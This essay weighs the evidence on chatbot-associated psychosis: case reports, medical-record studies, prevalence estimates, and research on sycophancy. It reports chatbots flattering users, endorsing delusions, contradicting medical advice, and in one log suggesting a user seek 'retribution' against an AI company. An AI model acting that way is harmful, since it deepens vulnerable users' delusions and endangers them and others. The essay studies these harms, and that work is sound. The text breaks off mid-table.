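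The hospital detained him and injected him with a sedative against his will. He went home on the fifth day and never took the antipsychotic he had agreed to take. Three weeks later his delusions were gone, and after seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

The order of events is clearer in this case than in most. The man uploaded the diary about a month before his family first noticed he was elated and unusually talkative, and his psychiatrist later read the entire chat log. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, so sleep loss probably doesn't explain the episode, although his family remembered him sleeping less on one trip. He is sure he would never have fallen ill without ChatGPT. Østergaard and the psychiatrist "fully agree", but concede that nobody can know what would have happened.

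They agree more firmly than the evidence justifies. Many people have their first manic episode in their twenties, and this man had a thesis to finish, a dying relative and a foot injury that kept him from exercising. Both his parents had also recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses. Uploading 200 pages of a diary could itself have been an early sign of mania. Seven healthy months are too few to rule out bipolar disorder, since years can pass between episodes.

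His recovery is also hard to interpret. Staff saw him improve on the ward while he kept writing to ChatGPT and it kept confirming his beliefs. But he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get discharged, so the apparent improvement doesn't count against the idea that ChatGPT was the main thing sustaining his delusions.

The hospital nearly missed the connection because nobody followed up when he mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about American cases, recognized himself and contacted the journalist. The article may therefore have influenced his account of the cause, though not the chat log.

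### Cases in which something else came first

In other published cases, the chatbot use clearly came after the illness began. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. A clinic diagnosed first-episode psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. This chatbot use can't have started an illness that the clinic was already treating, but it may have made recovery harder.

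Drugs complicate two more reports. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol before he became manic. ChatGPT then affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and contradicted medical advice. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also reports AI-associated psychosis in someone with a substance-induced psychosis.

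Even a long chat log doesn't always show whether the chatbot started the illness or only worsened it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages going back three months before they took her to hospital. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived with delusions of grandeur. She had also had a cold and complete insomnia for a week, with a slight fever and confusion that came and went. These symptoms can indicate a physical illness, and her doctors investigated that possibility extensively.

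Doctors choose which patients to write up, and unusual cases are more likely to reach a journal than ordinary ones. Half a dozen reports can suggest that both orders of events occur, but they can't show which is more common.

### Sakata's patients

Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who also tests language models for safety, wrote on X in 2025 that chatbots had worsened recent psychotic episodes in a dozen patients he had seen, more than any single case report covers. Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports 12 patients in hospital and three more in an outpatient clinic.

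The summary says these patients had "AI-induced psychosis", which is more than Sakata claimed. "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities," he told Slow Boring. He thinks chatbots speed up the illness and make it more severe. In the *Journal*, he called the chatbot "complicit" in a loop in which the patient presents the delusion as reality and the computer accepts it and reflects it back.

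Under Rothman and Greenland's definition, speeding up an episode is one way of causing it, so Sakata and Østergaard disagree only about whether the illness would have appeared at all without the chatbot. Sakata's twelve cases can't show which of them is right, because a psychiatrist on a hospital ward meets people after they have become ill and doesn't see those who chatted just as much and stayed well. His experience is better evidence that doctors were regularly meeting such patients, at least in a city where many people use AI.

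### The Vanderbilt records

Medical records also include patients whose cases no doctor wrote up. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had noticed more people arriving with AI-related delusions and searched their records to count them, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The results appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026.

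*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) drew on the clinical notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers searched the notes for AI-related words, kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read what the clinicians had written, which left 73 patients. Raters judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent of everyone in care. Another 28 had delusions about AI with no record of chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in ways unrelated to their illness, such as looking up recipes.

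| | Psychosis worsened by chatbot use (28) | Delusions about AI, no recorded use (28) | Neutral use (17) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 89% | 86% | 94% |

Half of the 56 patients whose psychosis involved AI had no recorded chatbot use, which suggests that AI can enter a delusion the way radio did, without a conversation. (Some of them may have used a chatbot without anyone writing it down.)

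The main finding is the difference in first episodes. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" because their experiences are confusing and odd. In this account, the illness begins first, the person asks a chatbot about it, and the answers make it worse.

How doctors take notes could also explain part of this difference. When a patient becomes psychotic for the first time, the doctor looks for a trigger and asks the family what has changed. A patient with long-standing schizophrenia may talk to ChatGPT just as much, but the doctor may not ask about it or think it important enough to record. The patients who had only AI-themed delusions were older, so age could also matter in that comparison, but it can't explain much of the gap with the neutral group.

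The estimates are also imprecise, because there were only 28 patients. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of patients in a first episode runs from about 42 to 76 per cent.

### Why there were so few catalysts

Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. They judged it an amplifier in 18 (64 per cent), an object of the delusion in 6 (21 per cent) and a catalyst in 3 (11 per cent). One case fitted none of the roles, and no case fitted another role, the coauthor, in which the user and the chatbot develop a harmful story together. The scheme comes from a paper by John Torous and two colleagues, according to the Harvard Gazette.

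The figures seem to support Sarma and Sakata. But the researchers define a catalyst as something that brings on new symptoms in "previously healthy individuals", and very few of their patients could meet that condition. Seventeen of the 28 were in a first episode and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients had taken it, perhaps for depression or anxiety, although some may have started it during the episode.

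The Danish man would count as a catalyst case under this definition. Ms. A probably wouldn't, because she had been treated for depression and anxiety, even though she had never been psychotic. The three catalyst cases are therefore a poor estimate of how many people had their first psychosis because of a chatbot. At least 7 of the 17 first-episode patients must have been in the amplifier group, because the other groups are too small to include them all. The amplifier label covers both worsening a psychosis that has already begun and pushing a troubled person into one, so the chatbot may have done either to these patients.

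The amplifier figure doesn't refute the explanation that heavy use is only a symptom, either. The researchers put patients in the group of 28 because the notes suggested that chatbot use had made them worse, which partly explains why most of them had an amplifier.

The raters were fairly consistent. They agreed on the role 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent if they had guessed in the same proportions. But raters can agree about a note and still be wrong about the patient. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system, all the patients came from one medical center, and the raters depended on what clinicians had asked and written down. If the Danish man had been a Vanderbilt patient, the raters might have found one passing mention of ChatGPT and missed the 200 pages of diary.

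### Cases after GPT-4o

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The June 2026 preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gave this timing more emphasis, stating that most patients presented "following the release of the more sycophantic GPT-4o". In the published paper, Bergson and colleagues still mention the timing but add that their study design can't establish causation.

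The later period makes up about 57 per cent of the study period, so if cases were equally likely at any time, we would expect about 16 of the 28 to fall in it. Chance is a poor explanation for the result, because 24 or more would fall there in only about one in 800 such studies.

But growth in chatbot use would by itself be expected to put more cases after May 2024. The study period begins the day after ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone used it, and by late 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Suppose patients used chatbots four and a half times as much, on average, after May 2024 as before. Then 24 of the 28 cases would fall in the later period even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than earlier models. That much growth is easy to believe. Clinicians also became more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answers, especially after the press reports of 2025.

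The link to GPT-4o is weak for other reasons too. ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, so the last eight months of the "after GPT-4o" period mostly cover the use of a different model. Comparing the number of cases per chatbot user before and after that change would be more informative. GPT-4o may well have been more dangerous than other models, but the evidence for that has to come from how it behaved, because these dates provide almost none.

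### The Danish records

Østergaard's group had done a similar search in Denmark, covering 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and 12 June 2025. The researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 126 patients whose notes contained one of these words.

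Aarhus University reports that chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of the patients. The most common problem was delusions, with 11 patients, and other cases involved self-harm, eating disorders or mania. According to the notes, 32 patients also used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

The Danish search is less likely than the Vanderbilt study to reflect publicity, because it ended the day before *The New York Times* published Kashmir Hill's report and most of the notes date from before the heaviest news coverage. Still, mentions of chatbots rose over time, and Østergaard thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of the technology.

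He also calls the 38 patients the "tip of the iceberg", because nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots. The records surely miss some harm, but they presumably also miss a lot of harmless use, since a doctor has little reason to note that a patient asked ChatGPT for help with a cover letter.

The Danish figures add little to the question of what starts the illness. Everyone in the search was a psychiatric patient, and the researchers counted a case as potentially harmful whether the chatbot stimulated a delusion or the delusion was merely about the chatbot. After the study, Østergaard directed his advice to people who already have a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, for whom he considers chatbots risky. His argument that chatbots can make healthy people ill depends much more on the man with the diary.

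### Chat logs with dates

Patient records usually contain a sentence or two about chatbot use, written after the patient became ill. A chat log dates every message, so it can show when a strange belief first appeared and whether the user or the chatbot introduced it. Messages sent at four in the morning can also show roughly when the user stopped sleeping.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them. The messages are a rich record of what these users and chatbots wrote to each other, but without the users' clinical records or logs from similar people who stayed well, the study can't show whether the illness or the heavy use came first.

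The study by UCSF and Stanford could fill some of this gap. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, which the researchers will compare with the patients' histories and treatment records. According to UCSF Magazine, the researchers want to find markers of illness, for example, whether people use different words or talk more when they are depressed or manic. Sarma also hopes to find markers that could warn of a crisis.

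In the Danish case, the man's psychiatrist had been unsure whether he had mania or another short-lived psychosis, and settled on mania months later, after the log showed how grandiose his beliefs had been.

The study invites psychiatric patients in general, so it should also include people with depression or anxiety who used chatbots heavily without becoming psychotic. The chatbot is a more likely cause if the psychotic patients were getting far more encouragement for odd ideas than the others months before their first symptoms, and a less likely one if the two groups' conversations looked much alike until those symptoms appeared.

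The patients who agree to take part may not be typical. Ms. A believed during her relapse that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, and someone in that state may not want to share the conversations with researchers. The first symptom is also hard to date when psychosis develops slowly. A man who starts asking ChatGPT about hidden patterns in March may have been ill since January.

### Following people before they fall ill

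Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by recruiting people while they are well and regularly recording their chatbot use, sleep, drug use and unusual beliefs. A single survey isn't enough. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, found that young adults at risk of psychosis were much more likely than others to report delusion-like interactions with chatbots. But they surveyed everyone only once and note that their study doesn't assess cause. People at risk might bring odd ideas to the chatbot or get them from it.

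A study that follows the general population would have to be very large. In the East Anglian study, about 3 in 10,000 people developed a psychosis each year. If that were the rate among light users and heavy use doubled it, researchers would need to follow roughly 30,000 people, half of them heavy users, for five years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A study of people whom a clinic already considers at high risk could be much smaller. If 10 per cent of light users and 20 per cent of heavy users in that group became psychotic within a year, following about 400 people would give the same chance.

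The smaller study could show only whether chatbots trigger psychosis in vulnerable people. It would include nobody like the Danish man, whom no clinic would have considered at high risk. It would also have to separate the effect of chatbots from that of loneliness or insomnia, either of which can lead to both heavy chatbot use and illness. Measuring loneliness and insomnia before heavy use begins would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

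A rise in psychosis diagnoses would not by itself show that chatbots cause the illness, because diagnoses were rising long before ChatGPT. In Ontario, people born in 1990–1994 were 74 per cent more likely to have a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder by age 20 than those born in 1975–1979, according to the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*. The youngest people in the later group turned 20 in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

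## How often it happens

Published figures for AI-associated psychosis range from 1 to more than 70 in 100,000, mostly because the sources counted different things. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), a post about the company's users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort a user's view of reality. Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in August 2025, and Bergson and colleagues searched the records of psychiatric patients at Vanderbilt.

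| Source | Per 100,000 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 70 | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week |
| *Who's in Charge?* | 76 | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | 10 | People in whom a friend, relative or colleague noticed "AI psychosis" in a year |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | 1 | The same, but only fully psychotic people with no known earlier risk factor |
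| Bergson and colleagues | 13 | Psychiatric patients whose notes link a worse psychosis to chatbot use, over more than three years |

None of these figures shows how many people became psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well.

### OpenAI's 0.07 per cent

OpenAI estimated that around 0.07 per cent of the users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". OpenAI's post doesn't give a number of people. Futurism explains that the widely repeated figure of 560,000 comes from the magazine *Wired*, which multiplied 0.07 per cent by the 800 million weekly users Sam Altman had recently announced.

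To find these users, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and had outside experts review them. The guides cover psychosis and mania as well as milder signals such as isolated delusions. A system then flagged conversations, but OpenAI's post gives few details about how it works. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished investigation by the British newspaper *The Observer*, reports that even members of OpenAI's wellbeing council didn't know how the company had reached its figure.

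OpenAI warns about false positives in a footnote, comparing its system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. In a hypothetical example, 3 in 10,000 weekly users are psychotic or manic. The system catches 80 per cent of them, but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 other users, such as a novelist working on a character or a woman asking about her father's delusions. It would then flag 2.4 ill people and 5 healthy ones in every 10,000 users. That total, 0.074 per cent, almost exactly matches OpenAI's figure, but two thirds of the people flagged would be well. OpenAI doesn't mention correcting for this in its post. The system could also miss many ill people who use ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks, such as help with spreadsheets.

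Even a correct flag doesn't show what the chatbot contributed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis should be a distinct diagnosis, notes that the figure doesn't distinguish users with psychosis in general from those with delusions associated with AI.

The share of messages is a small clue to how absorbed these users are. If they send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of trouble. If they send ten times as many, it is about one in seventy, which could mean a few odd remarks among many ordinary requests. OpenAI hasn't said which is closer to the truth.

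OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer percentage, but ChatGPT has grown. The company had more than 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). An OpenAI executive put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. At 0.07 per cent, that would be 840,000 people a week. But that figure assumes the rate has stayed the same for a year, despite different models and 400 million more users, and OpenAI said its estimates could change materially.

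### New cases in a year and flagged users in a week

According to *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, between 15 and 100 people in 100,000 develop psychosis each year. If the same rates hold for 800 million ChatGPT users, 120,000 to 800,000 of them would develop psychosis in a year even if chatbots had no effect.

The 560,000 flagged users fall inside that range, but this doesn't show the number is normal. The base rate includes each person once, in the year they first become ill. OpenAI counts everyone who shows signs in a given week, including people who have been ill for twenty years, and counts them again the next week if they still show signs.

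To compare the two, we need to know how long people stay ill. The yearly range is roughly 2,300 to 15,000 new cases a week. If each first episode lasted ten weeks, 23,000 to 150,000 users would be having one at any given time. If each lasted a year, the number would be 120,000 to 800,000. The longer duration is plausible, since NIMH says people commonly have symptoms for more than a year before getting treatment.

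People with long-standing illnesses add to that. About 1 per cent of people develop schizophrenia at some point, which would be up to 8 million of the 800 million users. Many of them aren't ill yet or have their symptoms under control, and people with schizophrenia may use ChatGPT less than others. But if only one in twenty showed signs in a given week, that would add 400,000 people, before counting anyone with mania. A number near 560,000 could therefore easily arise without ChatGPT making anybody ill, but the expected number is too uncertain to rule out that ChatGPT made many of those people ill.

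The weekly figure is just as hard to convert into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, to 29 million, if they are different people each week. The weekly figure is more useful for deciding how ChatGPT should respond to people who seem unwell, because it suggests that many of them are talking to ChatGPT.

*Who's in Charge?* has a similar problem, because it counts conversations rather than users. Its 0.076 per cent matches OpenAI's 0.07 only by coincidence. If every user had ten conversations a week and the severe ones were spread evenly, about 0.76 per cent of users would have at least one. If a few people had most of them, the share would be much smaller. The researchers also found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted, but a person can have a distorted view of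 a boss or an ex-husband without being anywhere near psychotic.

### Alexander's survey

Alexander avoided the problem of detecting illness in chats by asking people about those around them. He didn't tell readers the topic in advance, because people who had seen a case would have been more eager to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 395*, apparently the invitation, asks readers to decide before clicking the link whether they feel like taking a survey.

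Alexander got 4,156 responses. The main question was whether respondents, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7 per cent said yes. Alexander assumed that each response covered 150 people, so the 77 reported cases were among 623,400 people, or about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

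Few people could list their 100 closest friends, so Alexander tested the method on facts he could look up. He asked respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. Their answers implied that 0.3 per cent of people have an identical twin and 1.2 per cent of Americans are called Michael. The true rates are 0.4 and 1.3 per cent. This is good evidence that 150 is about the right number, but not that people can recognize psychosis in a colleague, which is much harder than knowing a colleague's name.

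Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed at least somewhat like psychosis:

- 19 people already had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.
- 19 had no such diagnosis but had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had no known risk factors and had picked up odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factors and seemed fully psychotic.

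The strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 comes from the last group, which had six of the sixty cases, or 10 per cent. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 5 to 20 per cent. Respondents mentioned risk factors only if they knew of them and thought to include them, so some of the six may have had a family history that their friends didn't know about.

The strict definition also leaves out people who were vulnerable but might have stayed well without a chatbot. If everyone in the group with major risk factors were such a case, the rate would be about 1 in 24,000, four times the strict estimate. But some of them would surely have become ill anyway, and others may never have been fully psychotic.

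The time period is another weak point. ChatGPT had been out for almost three years by August 2025, and if respondents remembered cases from two of those years, the yearly rates should be half as large. Alexander's readers are also richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people, and he couldn't tell whether this raised or lowered the result. He describes his figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate made when nobody else had tried to produce one.

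### Reports from volunteers

Larger collections of cases don't give a rate. The Human Line, a support group founded by Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, had collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies by April 2026, according to Pulitzer Center. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 accounts of harm, about half from the users themselves and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Of the 185 accounts, 102 involved delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious.

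These numbers can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people could have sent in a report. They are more useful for showing what the delusions are about, though they may mislead there too, since a man who believes he has awakened a machine is more likely to connect his trouble with a chatbot than one who believes his neighbors are spying on him. Only 5.9 per cent of the accounts mention earlier psychosis, whereas roughly one third of Alexander's cases had a known psychotic or bipolar illness. Families may be less likely to blame a chatbot when they already have another explanation.

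### One investor among thousands

The base rate also matters for judging Geoff Lewis's case. No diagnosis of him is public, but if we assume for the sake of argument that he had a first psychotic episode in 2025, we can estimate how likely such a case was to occur by chance.

About 46 in 100,000 people aged 30 to 59 have a first episode of psychosis each year, compared with 86 in 100,000 aged 15 to 29, according to Psychiatric News' *Early Identification of People With Psychosis Linked to Educating Outpatient Providers*, which reports on five large American health care systems. Lewis presumably belongs to the older group, since he became an entrepreneur in 2009. Nobody has counted the prominent technology figures who use chatbots every day, so the table uses three possible totals. For each, it gives the chance of at least one first episode in a year if chatbots have no effect.

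| Prominent daily users | Any first episode | If success halves the risk | Halved risk, and the case becomes public with a chatbot in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 37% | 21% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 11% |
| 50,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 44% |

The last column is based on a guess that one episode in twenty becomes public and visibly involves a chatbot, and the result depends heavily on that share. If it were one in five, the 11 per cent in the middle row would be 37 per cent. The 11 per cent would also rise, to 26 per cent, if the period covered were the roughly two years and eight months between ChatGPT's release and Lewis's video.

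The choice of group is harder to settle, because people chose to describe Lewis as a major AI investor after seeing who he was. Few people have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI companies, so a case among them by chance would be very surprising. But the group becomes much larger if it includes everyone whose breakdown would have been just as striking, such as senators, film stars and the heads of chip companies.

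On most of these assumptions, one case ranges from expected to mildly surprising, which again fits Yudkowsky's "small iota" of bad news. A few more cases would be much more surprising. With 10,000 people and the assumptions that give 26 per cent, the chance of three or more such cases by July 2025 was about 1 in 280.

### The case that the alarm is exaggerated

David Sacks made this case bluntly on the *All-In* podcast on 15 August 2025, in a segment titled "AI Psychosis: what it looks like and why it's happening" (All-In, 2025). He said he had to "call bullshit on the whole concept" and asked, "People doing too much research?" He said it "feels like the moral panic that was created over social media", but updated for AI. Gizmodo, which quotes him, reports that he accepted that the United States had a mental health crisis but didn't think AI was to blame.

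Sacks gave no figures in the passages Gizmodo quotes. A stronger sceptical argument than his is that the studies that have caused the most alarm count psychoses involving a chatbot, and none shows that more people are becoming psychotic overall. That count was bound to rise from zero after 2022, even if the same people would have become psychotic anyway, with different delusions.

Delusions have drawn on new inventions before. In the late 1300s, Charles VI of France came to believe he was made of glass, and he had iron rods sewn into his clothes so he wouldn't break. Scores of Europeans had the same delusion over the next two centuries, as Venetian craftsmen learned to make clear glass. Psychiatrists now link the delusion's spread to the novelty of the material, the Pulitzer Center reports. A doctor who counted cases of "glass psychosis" in those years would have found an epidemic, but the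 count wouldn't have shown that glass was causing the psychosis.

Press attention can inflate the count further, because families looking for an explanation may adopt one they read in the news. It also uncovers real cases. Pulitzer Center describes Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who began talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot, for hours at a time, stopped sleeping, and saw lines of code in front of his eyes. Doctors detained him in a psychiatric hospital in April 2025 and let him use his devices because they didn't yet connect his symptoms with the chatbot. Jim already suspected Grok while he was ill but couldn't make himself understood, so the suspicion didn't come from the news article that told him of similar cases months later. His doctors now believe that heavy chatbot use led to the episode, though he also had post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of drug use.

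The lack of a proven rise in psychosis is also weak evidence that chatbots have no effect, because a real effect could be too small to detect. The five health care systems' rates imply about 114,000 new cases a year among Americans aged 15 to 59. If every American used a chatbot and Alexander's strict estimate were right, chatbots would add about 3,400 cases, or 3 per cent. NIMH's upper estimate of the base rate is almost seven times its lower one, so a 3 per cent increase could easily go unnoticed.

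Sacks's comparison with social media is also inconclusive. In March 2026, seven months after he spoke, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm caused by addictive features of their products. A jury can be wrong about science, but the alarm over social media was evidently not so clearly mistaken that it discredits the alarm over chatbots. People can also exaggerate the danger of something that does real harm to a few.

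### A small risk for a billion people

Even a tiny added risk can harm a lot of people if enough of them take it. When OpenAI's figures came out, the percentages were all well below 1, but Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that millions of people were sending ChatGPT messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm.

Alexander's strict estimate suggests that ChatGPT adds one case of psychosis a year per 100,000 users. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 12,000 people a year. If the estimate is ten times too high, the number is 1,200, and if it is ten times too low, 120,000. Sceptics who call the risk to an average user negligible and critics who say thousands of people are falling ill can therefore both be right.

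The multiplication is valid only if chatbots add some risk, and a huge number of users isn't evidence that they do. The multiplication also leaves out anyone a chatbot has helped, for example by persuading them to see a doctor early.

The average may also hide a much larger risk for a few people. Someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT for a recipe is probably in no danger. If the whole added risk fell on the 1 per cent of users who talk to it most, those 12,000 cases would come from 12 million people. Their added risk would be 100 in 100,000 a year, equal to NIMH's highest estimate of the risk of developing psychosis from all causes.

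## Which features of a chatbot feed delusions

If most of the added risk falls on the people who talk to ChatGPT most, what it writes to them matters a great deal. It also matters for blame, since OpenAI can't choose only users who are immune to psychosis but can change how its chatbot behaves. Critics suspect five features: sycophancy, memory across chats, very long conversations, claims of feeling or consciousness, and constant availability. Researchers have good evidence that some models agree with delusions far more readily than others, and that long conversations make even a good model worse, but they have almost no evidence on the effects of memory and availability.

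### What deluded users and chatbots wrote to each other

In 2025 Jared Moore, an AI researcher at Stanford, led a test of chatbots used for therapy, with invented patients. The chatbots expressed stigma toward people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Moore told Harrison Dupré that using real users' data seemed like the natural next step. This led to the March 2026 study of 19 users' chat logs.

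Moore and colleagues listed 28 behaviors, such as a user declaring love for the chatbot, and had a language model check every message for them. Where the logs identify the chatbot, it is mostly GPT-4o. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way (the figure in the paper's introduction is more than 80), and 37.5 per cent attached grand significance to the user or the conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same logs, found endorsements of delusions in 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 per cent of the users'.

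These percentages may be too high. In 280 random checks, ten for each behavior, the language model marked the behavior as present 49 times. A majority of human raters agreed with only 19 of those labels and found 6 cases the model had missed, so the true rates could be about half the published ones on average, though the error varies by behavior. The definition of sycophancy is also broad. It includes summarizing what the user has just said, which therapists do all the time. Such summaries account for 36.3 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

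Two of the researchers read every message that the software had flagged as expressing thoughts of suicide or violence, and confirmed 69 for suicide and 82 for violence. After users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed them to help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9 per cent. It discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of cases. The paper's introduction and chart give the rate at which it encouraged violent thoughts as a third, but another passage gives 17 per cent, perhaps through confusion with the rate for discouraging them. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then seek retribution.

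All 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't show how many others received similar messages and ignored them.

### Sycophancy

Training on human approval can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Developers typically use people's choices between answers to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. If people choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55 per cent of the time, flattery scores a little higher every time, so the training keeps pushing the chatbot toward it. The chatbot can then end up flattering users in more than 55 per cent of its answers, including in conversations where the user is badly wrong.

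This seems to be roughly what happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The withdrawal restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which wasn't neutral either. Eugene Torres asked about simulation theory and Allan Brooks asked about pi in May, so the withdrawn update can't explain what ChatGPT told them after that.

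GPT-4o was already prone to agreeing with delusions before the update. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on 589 passages from 18 of the users' logs. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another language model then scored. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 endorsed the delusion in 36.7 per cent of its replies, compared with 18.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. This is much better evidence against GPT-4o than the dates of the Vanderbilt cases. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original conversations and was continuing text in its own style. But GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, endorsed the delusion nearly as often, in 32.1 per cent of its replies.

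A chatbot can be warm without feeding delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and Varadarajan, 2026) tested six models on pairs of simulated users who were equally distressed, with only one user in each pair deluded. The models detected distress about equally often in both, but took steps to protect the deluded user up to 4.5 times less often. These failures were linked to how far the model had accepted the user's premises, not to how much sympathy it had expressed. A reply such as "that sounds frightening" is probably much safer than "you're right, they are watching you".

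Telling the models to assess the user's distress made matters worse when the user was deluded. Instructions that mentioned delusions and explained how to respond to them worked, but only if the model first detected the delusion, which the weakest models did unreliably.

Reducing flattery may not be enough, either. *Characterizing the spiral*, a hypothesis paper by psychiatrists in Britain and Germany, distinguishes sycophancy from two other chatbot behaviors. A chatbot mirrors the user's vocabulary and sentence patterns, and it elaborates on the user's ideas with new details. Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, quotes the paper's suggestion that together these features may "actively reinforce and elaborate false beliefs". A chatbot could avoid compliments and still add codenames and a chain of command to a conspiracy, much as ChatGPT did with Geoff Lewis's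 containment files. The paper cites some evidence for each behavior separately but presents their combined effect as a hypothesis.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

A flattering chatbot can draw even a careful reasoner into delusion, according to a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). An ideal Bayesian is someone who changes their mind exactly as the rules of probability require.

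The user in the model is unsure about a claim that is in fact false, for example, that vaccines are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user says whether she thinks the claim is true. If she is 70 per cent confident in it, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says it is.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which may point toward the claim or away from it.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and tells the truth. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what the user just said, even if it has to make it up.
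4. The user updates her belief.

The update rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this reply if the claim is true ÷ probability of this reply if the claim is false)

In the simulations, each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true, and a 2 in 5 chance if it is false. A user who trusts the chatbot therefore multiplies the odds she gives the claim by 1.5 after each supporting reply and divides them by 1.5 after each opposing one.

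| Supporting replies minus opposing ones | Odds that the claim is true | User's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
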